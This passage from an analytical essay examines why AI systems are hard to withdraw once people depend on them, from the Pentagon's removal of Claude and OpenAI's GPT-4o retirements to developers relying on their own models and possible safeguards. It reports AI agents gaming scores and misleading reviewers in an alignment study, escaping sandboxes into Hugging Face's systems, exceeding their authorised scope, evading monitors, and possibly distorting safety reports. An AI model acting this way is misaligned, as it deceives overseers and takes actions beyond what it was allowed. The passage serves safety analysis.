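Other features of this case make withdrawal look easier than it may be elsewhere. Staff were under orders, rival companies were eager to take over, and the integration was fairly shallow in one respect. Kahn said in March that the Department used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, on top of existing software and without any connection to weapons. An organisation that had let an AI system run whole processes would have more to rebuild.

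The delay matters even though the Department completed the withdrawal. If it had found a dangerous fault in the model on 6 March and removed the model at the same pace, it would have been exposed to that fault until October. That period would carry about a fifth of the total risk if the risk were spread evenly over the three years the Department expected to use the system. An emergency might have sped up the removal, but commanders would then have lost the tool in the middle of the war, before a replacement was ready.

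### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and disabled both on 12 June to comply with a government directive. It complied immediately, whereas the Pentagon had needed seven months. Anthropic restored access from 1 July.

Almost nobody can have come to depend on a model in three days. Customers had not had time to rebuild their software around the new models or forget their old ways of working, and the older Claude models were still available. Customers lost little besides the improvement, and switching back took almost no effort.

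Technical arrangements also made some withdrawals easier. A developer that runs a model on servers it controls can turn it off for every customer at once. At the Pentagon, by contrast, staff had to find and remove each integration separately, and contractors had to do the same in their own systems.

The suspension is good evidence that a government can stop a newly released model and that a large developer will comply, but it is weak evidence about stopping a model later. The models were unavailable for 19 days, which is too short a time to learn whether customers would have accepted a permanent loss. It also does not show what would have happened if the directive had arrived a year after launch, or if it had covered the older models.

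### GPT-4o

GPT-4o shows more clearly how time and substitutes matter, because OpenAI withdrew it, in one form or another, three times.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company began restoring the previous version within days. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a trial had liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. The withdrawal was easy because users knew the old version and had not yet got used to the new one.

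The second attempt failed. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without notice, after people had been using it for 15 months. OpenAI considered GPT-5 the better model, but many users disagreed. Some had adapted their work to GPT-4o's style, and some had grown attached to its warmth and described losing it as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

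OpenAI's reversal shows how quickly customers' attachment to a model can influence the people who decide whether to withdraw it. Executives could see the complaints and the threats to cancel subscriptions, and they changed their minds in less time than the Pentagon needed to begin its transition. But safety concerns were not why OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, so bringing it back did not mean abandoning a safety decision. The model was also easy to restore, because the company was still running it for software developers.

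In January 2026 OpenAI announced again that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this time with two weeks' notice, and it did so on 13 February despite renewed protests. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the attachment, because most people use ChatGPT without paying and could not have chosen the model. Even 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users is several hundred thousand people. Still, most subscribers had switched to other models, and by then OpenAI had released newer ones with a warmer manner.

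Users forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back after it was first withdrawn, but six months later the company retired it for good. Length of use cannot explain why the second withdrawal lasted, since the model had by then been in use for longer. The substitutes had improved, and OpenAI could now see how few customers it was likely to upset.

### Italy's ban and other interruptions

Unexpected interruptions can show what happens to people's work when a system disappears. In the best-known case, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. ChatGPT was then four months old.

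The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from GitHub, a site where people store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries. Their first study, of more than 8,000 professional users, found that output in Italy fell by around half in the first two business days after ChatGPT became unavailable there, then recovered. Searches for ways around internet blocks rose at the same time, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Part of the recovery may therefore have come from people regaining access to ChatGPT rather than learning to work without it.

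Their later and larger study, of over 36,000 users, found more mixed effects. During the ban, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. One possible reason is that beginners had spent time following poor suggestions, while experts had given ChatGPT work they could check quickly. The two studies do not support any single figure for the effect of losing ChatGPT. They are also limited evidence about present systems, which can do far more of a programmer's job than ChatGPT could in spring 2023.

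Outages are a second source of evidence. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that American share trading volumes fell while ChatGPT was down, particularly for companies that had just published news, which suggests that some investors were using it to digest announcements quickly. Outages can show how much people use a system, but they are weak evidence of whether people could replace it, because they usually end within hours and users expect them to. A trader might wait until the afternoon even if he could trade without the system, and nobody would sign a contract with another supplier to cover one morning.

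### What customers say about their dependence

Surveys of adoption have a similar weakness. The US Census Bureau, for example, has asked businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. A bakery that used a chatbot once to name a product can answer yes, and so can a software company that couldn't meet its deadlines without its coding agent. The question has no commercial sponsor and is useful for tracking the spread of AI, but it was not designed to measure how businesses would be affected if they lost access to AI.

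Companies that sell AI systems ask users about the benefits. In connection with its October agreement, Anthropic said that about 500 American government organisations used Claude, that weekly users of its government product had risen about eightfold since February, and that use in federal civilian agencies had risen around twentyfold in a year. It also cited a four-week pilot with 34 developers in Utah's state agencies, 71 per cent of whom reported saving at least 20 hours. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* notes that nobody has independently verified these figures.

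Taken at face value, the pilot results mean that about 24 people saved at least five hours a week, a substantial benefit, if the 20 hours refer to the whole period. They don't show how hard switching would be, because the developers had worked without Claude a month earlier and could presumably have done so again. The growth figures are better evidence because they cover months in which the administration had told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, although they include state and local governments that the instruction did not bind.

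The terms of sale may increase agencies' dependence on Claude. Agencies could previously buy access for a nominal $1, an offer due to expire at the end of October. Under the new agreement they pay for what they use, with no minimum commitment, so on paper they can leave at any time. Any that stay will do so because of the work they have come to do with Claude, and those that expanded their use at the nominal price will find out what that work costs when they are billed for it.

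The Pentagon asked about reliance most directly. In February it told Boeing and Lockheed Martin to analyse how far they relied on Claude, and it later ordered contractors generally to report their reliance and start winding it down. A regulator worried about indispensability would want this information. But the contractors knew that the Pentagon was about to ban Claude, so they had reason to play down their need for it. They were also already using Claude when the request came, and their answers could affect little except the timetable for removing it.

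### Which withdrawals held

| Withdrawal | Time in use | What users could fall back on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattering update, April 2025 | Days | The previous version | Immediate, and it held |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 3 days | Older Claude models | Immediate, lifted from 1 July |
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | 4 months | Earlier methods, or ways around the block | Lifted after about 4 weeks, with some evasion |
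| GPT-4o, August 2025 | 15 months | GPT-5, which many users disliked | Reversed within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 21 months | Newer models that most users had already chosen | Went ahead despite protests |
| Claude at the Pentagon, March 2026 | 1 to 2 years | Rival models that still needed approval, or manual work | Complete after 7 months, by the Department's account |

The quick withdrawals all involved systems that people had barely started to use. Time probably matters because it lets people build things around a system and forget their older methods, so its effect depends on what they do during it. A company that keeps a second supplier ready may be able to leave after five years more easily than one that put all its records into a single product in the first six months. GPT-4o's final retirement also suggests that longer use does not always make withdrawal harder, since it followed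 the longest use in the table and met less effective resistance than the attempt in August.

How much the person deciding stands to lose from a withdrawal seems to matter at least as much as what can replace the system. Hegseth did not have to redo a dataset in Excel himself, and the analysts and contractors who did could delay his order but not cancel it. Italy's regulator did not need ChatGPT for its work either. OpenAI's managers, by contrast, stood to lose subscribers through their own decision in August 2025, and they reversed it within a week. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and Hegseth did bear some of the burden, because he was also responsible for the war. That may be why he allowed six months.

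An outsider who loses nothing by withdrawing a system may withdraw one that people would be better off keeping, as many in the Pentagon thought Hegseth had done. The opposite danger, keeping a system that should be withdrawn, is greater when developers decide about their own systems, because they would lose revenue and often the use of the system as well. In no recorded case have people who depended on a long-used system, with no good substitute, been left to decide whether to withdraw it over a serious suspicion of misalignment.

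## Developers' reliance on their own systems for revenue, research and safety work

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also depend on them. They sell access to the systems, use them to write software and run experiments, and have begun to use them for research into making later systems safe. A developer that considers withdrawing a model therefore has its own work to lose, which makes its position more like that of the Pentagon's analysts than that of Hegseth, who gave the order.

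### Why the next release matters most for revenue

Anthropic first published detailed accounts on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion. The net loss is misleading because $72.4 billion of it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, is a paper charge that arose as the company's rising valuation made its convertible notes and similar instruments more valuable. The operating loss was $693 million. Revenue was $4.6 billion for the whole of 2025, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports, and $386 million for 2024.

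These figures are more reliable than most numbers about AI companies' income, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits. Newspapers often quote a "run rate", which scales up a recent month's revenue to a full year, but Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) points out that Anthropic left that figure blank. The most recent number, third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, comes from Bloomberg rather than the filing, and is cited by the blogger Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

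Customers can leave a current model quickly. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, so they can reduce their spending by sending work elsewhere. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Anthropic warns investors that large customers could reduce or stop their spending.

The third quarter gives some idea of how much revenue a company can lose by falling behind. Revenue grew by about 145 per cent between the first quarter and the second, but by only 45 per cent between the second and the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a run of models that users liked less than competitors' models. At the earlier rate, third-quarter revenue would have been about $28 billion, $11 billion more than it was. The $11 billion is an upper limit on the revenue lost by falling behind, because no company keeps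 up such growth for long, and Mowshowitz also mentions problems with data retention and a possible summer lull.

Competitors keep developers under pressure to release new models. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5 per cent of the cost per task. OpenAI also charges 20 per cent less for it than for GPT-6 Astra. Buyers who believe the claim have a reason to switch to OpenAI unless Anthropic soon offers something better.

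A developer that withholds its next model therefore keeps its current revenue for a while but gives up the growth its investors and suppliers are counting on. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, so it could have covered that expense at the same rate for seven years with no revenue. A delay of a few months would not threaten its survival. But Kahawatungu calculates that the computing contracts named in the prospectus total about $637 billion, and Mowshowitz puts all such commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic can pay for these only if its revenue keeps rising steeply, which requires better models.

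### How much of their own research the models do

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve themselves, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. The company already relies on Claude for much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers still direct and review the work. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

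In September it published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no person involved). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

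IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its July work records, including Slack messages. Claude studied how staff did each task, and a separate Claude rated how automated it was. A model's rating of how much models contribute is weak evidence, and "leads" doesn't specify how much the supervisor had to correct.

OpenAI uses a different measure. In a September post, *Research acceleration*, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that somebody had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

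No outsider has checked any of these figures. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about the same access as its own employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, so outsiders may soon be able to check its figures.

A developer that gives up one model can usually fall back on the previous one, so the loss that matters for a release decision is the difference between the two. None of the measures gives that difference, but one of Anthropic's tests suggests how large it would be. In this test, models rewrite the code that trains a small AI system so that it runs faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

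The other test used 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Shown only the work up to that point, Opus 4.5 proposed a better next step than the human in 51 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview in 64 per cent, as judged by another Claude. Going back from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.5, a model about five months older, would be a substantial loss for Anthropic but would not stop its research. It would lose far more if it suspected a fault in all its recent models, which could share one because it trains them in similar ways.

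### The argument from safety research

Withholding a capable system may also slow the research meant to make such systems safe. This consideration differs from revenue in whom it moves. A committee member who would sacrifice any amount of profit to prevent a disaster can ignore the sales forecast, but cares more than anyone about losing a tool that might help to prevent one. The argument runs as follows:

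1. Developers will go on building more capable systems, so safety research has to keep pace.
2. There are too few human researchers to do that work in time.
3. The new system would do a useful part of it, and would do more than existing systems can.
4. Withholding the system would keep it from that work.
5. The safety gained would outweigh the danger of using the system.

Anthropic's statements support the claim that safety research is urgent. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes its warning to investors that using AI in its research may advance capabilities faster than it can develop matching safety measures. Developers create part of this urgency themselves, since a developer that stopped using the system would also slow its own progress. The argument for continuing to use the system therefore depends on competitors carrying on regardless.

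The claim that researchers are scarce is easier to accept. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, because there are more promising ideas than people to try them. Models can relieve the shortage even if they have poor judgement about what to study. *Alignment is not solved* argues that researchers would get far more done if AI took over all the engineering. Models could also make up for poor judgement by trying many things, filtering the results and repeating the most interesting experiments several times.

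### What automated researchers can do

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first large experiment on whether models can do alignment research. Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23 per cent of the performance lost through weak supervision. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

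A larger study followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In it, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and invented facts. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results but were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

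The researchers scored each method on three to five public tests by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Training that raises a model's honesty from 60 to 90 per cent of cases closes three quarters of the gap to complete honesty. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests scores 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent under an ordinary average. The researchers rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

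The agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. For all ten misbehaviours, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger and, for the most part, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

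Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers, who averaged two and a half years in the field, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so a full run with five agents cost at most $960 in model fees, less than the $1,200 that one researcher earned for eight hours.

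The agents had an advantage because they could revise their ideas repeatedly, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw a score. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts on noisy tests, some of which were bound to score well by luck. The size of their lead depends on which humans they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human proposals averaged 20 per cent, but Anthropic adds that Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see the study as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. In their view, people should choose what to measure, agents should find promising methods and people should refine them.

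They then ran a test closer to the case that matters, in which a model helps to align a stronger successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had used about 2,400 training examples to close 65 per cent of the gap on a simulated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score used in the comparison, while Anthropic's own training had to deal with far more than ten problems.

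All this supports the claim that AI can do useful safety research where a good test exists. But there is no such test for the failures a release committee fears most, such as a system that conceals its aims well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous behaviour may be too new or too rare to measure. Other failures might appear only in tasks that last for days, so agents could try far fewer ideas and alignment might improve more slowly than capability. Chen and colleagues also cite Bowkis and others, who argue that automated research is dangerous where people have to judge the results themselves, because the same weaknesses in human judgement let errors through.

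### When a system produces the evidence about itself

The models that help with safety research also help to decide whether models are safe. In the August study, Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked the code for rule-breaking before each run, and afterwards confirmed suspected cases of cheating. It found 39 cases in 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, agents tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan, but none of those eight reached the top three on its leaderboard.

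Catching these attempts was fairly easy because the agents wrote down what they were doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, but warns that future models may not reveal their misbehaviour in their reasoning. A model checking the agents' work could also let such attempts pass if it shared the agents' aims. Nothing in the study suggests this happened, and the hidden tests offer some protection, since a method that works on data the agents never saw is useful whoever invented it.

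Only some results can be checked without trusting the model that produced them. In September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments in which it trains its models. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. An escape shows that the environment has a flaw, whatever the agent's motives. OpenAI also concluded that no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. That conclusion depends on how thoroughly the agents searched, and an agent that wanted to keep an exit open could have searched less thoroughly. OpenAI nevertheless expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

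Developers could avoid some of these problems by using older models. Sonnet 5 improved a model more capable than itself, and by August Anthropic had stronger models than either Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8. If trusted older models can do most of the research, a developer loses much less by isolating a suspicious new one, though the figures for Mythos Preview suggest that it would still lose speed and some quality. Researchers also need the new system itself for some work, such as learning how it deceives people, but they can study it in a sealed environment without letting it write the company's code.

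A system that speeds up safety research will usually speed up everything else as well, which is another problem for the claim that the benefits outweigh the danger. Suppose that at the present pace researchers need three years to learn how to control some type of system, and developers need two years to build it. A model that doubles the speed of both reduces these times to eighteen months and one year. The dangerous system still arrives before researchers know how to control it, and everyone has a year less to prepare. Whether the model helps depends on which work it accelerates more and on how the developer divides its use.

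In one week of July, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development on safety. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12 per cent. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a model does, so these shares understate its effort. Even so, a developer that kept a dangerous system for safety research would have a stronger case if it used the system mainly for that research.

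### Internal use after a refusal

A developer can use a system for safety research without releasing it to the public, although it gives up the revenue from sales. Release may help the research indirectly, by funding it and letting outsiders study the system, but these are weaker reasons for release.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but its staff were using it when they estimated in March that they were producing four times as much. As in the earlier example of the cancelled launch, withholding a model from the public while staff use it does little to reduce the risk that the model is misaligned and acts on it. Such a model may gain more from working close to the code that trains its successors than from answering customers' questions.

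Internal models can also be less safe than the ones customers get. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training. In another report, OpenAI describes a persistent new model that, during internal tests, often looked for ways to act outside its sandbox when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The pre-release model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a decision to withhold it from the public would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the model and barred researchers from using it (OpenAI, 2026).

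Developers rely on monitoring to make internal use of their systems acceptable. In August, about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and staff look at roughly 50 of them. These numbers could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitors miss a lot, and finding out which would require testing the monitors. At OpenAI, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but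 they had not verified the fixes.

### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved release

Developers have stopped some of this work when it went wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks in which they could execute code or reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A second reason for the pause was early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

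Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued during the pause. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI wrote that the new security had caused great cost and delay, and estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. It moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. That fits the argument from safety research and also shows how persuasive it can be, because the work meant to make the models safe was an early reason to switch them back on.

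OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the pause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a new test, based partly on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and Astra did so in none. The pause may therefore have produced a real improvement. However, only OpenAI ran the test, and the result is open to Carlsmith's worry that developers may teach a system to avoid only the faults they can detect.

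On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally, while customers kept the products they already had. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, once it had fixed the flaws its agents had found. This is the best recorded example of a developer giving up internal use of its strongest models, and OpenAI did so within weeks of calling automated research a milestone. The loss was limited, though, because OpenAI could expect to use the models again soon.

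Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to launch a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Customers waited a little longer for an upgrade and OpenAI probably lost some sales, but the company never had to choose between releasing a dangerous model and releasing no new model at all. The launch claims reported by IBTimes UK are about professional work and cost, and do not establish whether GPT-6.2 stays within its scope.

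### Anthropic's pause and its abandoned promise

In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted cybersecurity tests run by outsiders and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It continued to sell its models, and 9to5Mac reported the release of Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. As at OpenAI, the pause affected how the company trained its next models but had almost no effect on current revenue.

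Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as models become more capable, had committed the company to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now relies instead on published plans for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

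There is a serious case for this change, because a careful developer that stops alone may leave the lead to less careful ones, as Carlsmith feared, and lose its influence and its best research tools. But a developer with a large lead can pause without losing much. The new condition therefore keeps a pause possible when the developer would lose little and removes that possibility when competition means it would lose a lot, which is when a promise would have been most useful. Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a statement that Anthropic will not slow down by itself. The only step Anthropic has committed to taking alone is admitting outside evaluators.

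The August pauses show that Anthropic and OpenAI will accept some delay and expense without a binding promise to do so. But every pause ended within weeks, and existing products kept bringing in money, so the pauses don't show what either company would do if a fault took a year to fix. The companies were also responding to visible incidents, two of which had outside victims who could complain. A warning that comes only from an internal test is easier to explain away, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case here in which such a warning seems to have been enough to make a developer act.

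Government pressure explains little of this restraint, though it played a larger part in the suspension of Fable 5 in June. Fear of such pressure, of lawsuits and of bad publicity may explain more, but outsiders cannot distinguish these motives from concern about the danger itself.

Outsiders also depend on the companies to tell them what happened. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, so nobody outside the company could have objected beforehand. Companies have reason to announce a pause because it makes them look responsible, but a committee that saw a worrying result and decided to continue would have little reason to publish it.

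## Measures that protect the decision

Deployers can protect a release decision against a misleading system by getting better evidence, and against their own dependence by making the system easier to give up. Neither protection can replace the other. Suppose a system in use has a 5 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1000, and deployers who depend on it would lose 70 by giving it up. The system has distorted a safety report so that it gives the chance as 1 per cent. The deployers could commission an audit that finds the true figure. They could also keep a substitute ready, so that giving up the system would lose them only 15 (10 from poorer work and 5 from switching).

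| What the deployers believe | No substitute (they withdraw above 7%) | Substitute ready (they withdraw above 1.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, from the distorted report | Keep the system | Keep the system |
| 5%, from a perfect audit | Keep the system | Withdraw it |

The audit corrects the estimate, but it doesn't retrain staff or rewrite software, so the expected loss of 50 from staying is still smaller than the 70 they would lose by leaving. The substitute greatly reduces the loss from leaving, but people who estimate the danger at 1 per cent still see no reason to leave. A substitute also helps somewhat, though indirectly, against deception. A distorted report has to bring the estimate below 1.5 per cent instead of 7, and managers who can leave easily have less reason to want to believe it.

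### Keeping the system out of the evidence

The simplest defence against persuasion is evidence the system cannot alter. Staff can record its actions on a machine it cannot write to, use ordinary software to score any test that has a right answer, and give the committee the raw results with every summary. A misleading summary would then conflict with records the committee could check, but this helps only if someone checks them. Anthropic's staff, for example, read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts its monitors flag. Choosing some records for review at random would stop a model from steering people towards the harmless ones, though a small sample could easily miss a rare fault.

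Secure records don't help if the system recognises a test and behaves well during it, as Ofria's digital organisms did. Even an accurate record of the test then won't show how the system usually behaves. Testers can only reduce that problem by making the tests more like real use.

Committee members can also refuse to consult the system about itself. They lose little by this, since its assurances are weak evidence anyway, and it prevents the system from flattering or pleading with them directly. But they still read reports from staff who work with the system all day, so it may influence them indirectly. Barring those staff from using it would slow the assessment a great deal. A compromise is to let a different model help with the analysis. If that model is the system's predecessor, as when Anthropic had Opus 4.5 score the training tasks for Opus 4.6, it may miss the same problems the system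 would.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators from other organisations don't lose revenue when a launch is delayed. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed such evaluators in the company, where they could watch how staff use a model before its release and read the records behind a system card. They might also see a worrying result that managers had decided to ignore and that outsiders would otherwise never hear about.

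Evaluators' independence depends on who chooses and pays them, whether they can publish without permission, and whether the company can dismiss them or refuse to let them return the next year. Even when the company cooperates, evaluators can run out of time or access. METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring when the company resumed training. Evaluators also can only report what they find, and managers may read an accurate report and still keep the model in use for its revenue.

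Some politicians want to make outside scrutiny compulsory. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has published recommendations to have independent auditors continuously evaluate large developers instead of relying on the companies' own reports. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that companies would have to report serious safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

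Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the oversight of advanced AI. The new version would require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Such audits could cover internal use, which a decision about public release does not affect. Trahan's Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

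In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, fears that compulsory standards would lead companies to aim only for the official minimum and stop trying to be safer than their competitors. He was criticising a bill about shutdowns, but audits carry the same risk, perhaps a greater one, because a company can show a passed audit to customers and to its own doubters.

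### Rules fixed in advance

A committee can decide before any testing which results will stop a release. At that stage nobody has talked to the system or built anything on it, so it has had little chance to persuade the committee or become indispensable. Suppose the rule is that a model will not be released if it exceeds its authority in more than 1 per cent of tests. Managers who later see a result of 3 per cent will find it hard to dismiss as a fluke, especially if the rule also fixes the number of tests, so that they cannot order another round only when they dislike the first.

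Such rules work badly for faults that their writers did not foresee. A system that knows the limit may also stay just below it during testing. And the people who wrote a rule can usually rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. A rule would constrain them more if changing it required an outsider's consent or several months' notice, so that they could not repeal it as soon as it became inconvenient.

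### Making a system easier to give up

Businesses already get advice on how to leave an AI supplier. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, recommends that they list the critical processes that use AI models and the providers behind each, then prepare a fallback for the most important ones. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, advises them to avoid unnecessary dependence on any single provider. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* suggests that chief information officers consider shutdown capabilities in vendor contracts. The advice concerns business continuity in general, but a company that followed it would lose less by withdrawing a dangerous system. Guccione expects smaller companies to be the most exposed because they cannot invest in as many models.

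Few organisations seem well prepared. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60 per cent Kiteworks had forecast. Stopping an agent is also easier than replacing it, and a company that can shut one down immediately may still have nobody who can do its work.

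A rehearsal would test that harder half. The hospital with the two wards, for instance, could work without its AI system for one day a month. The staff would keep their skills, and the managers would learn how many more nurses they would need without it. Managers who had wrongly believed the system irreplaceable would discover their mistake.

Short rehearsals make withdrawal look easier than it is, because people can put off difficult work until the system returns. Longer rehearsals are more informative but disrupt more work. Keeping people skilled is also expensive, since the organisation pays them to practise work that a machine does more cheaply. As long as nothing goes wrong, cutting their jobs looks like an obvious way to save money.

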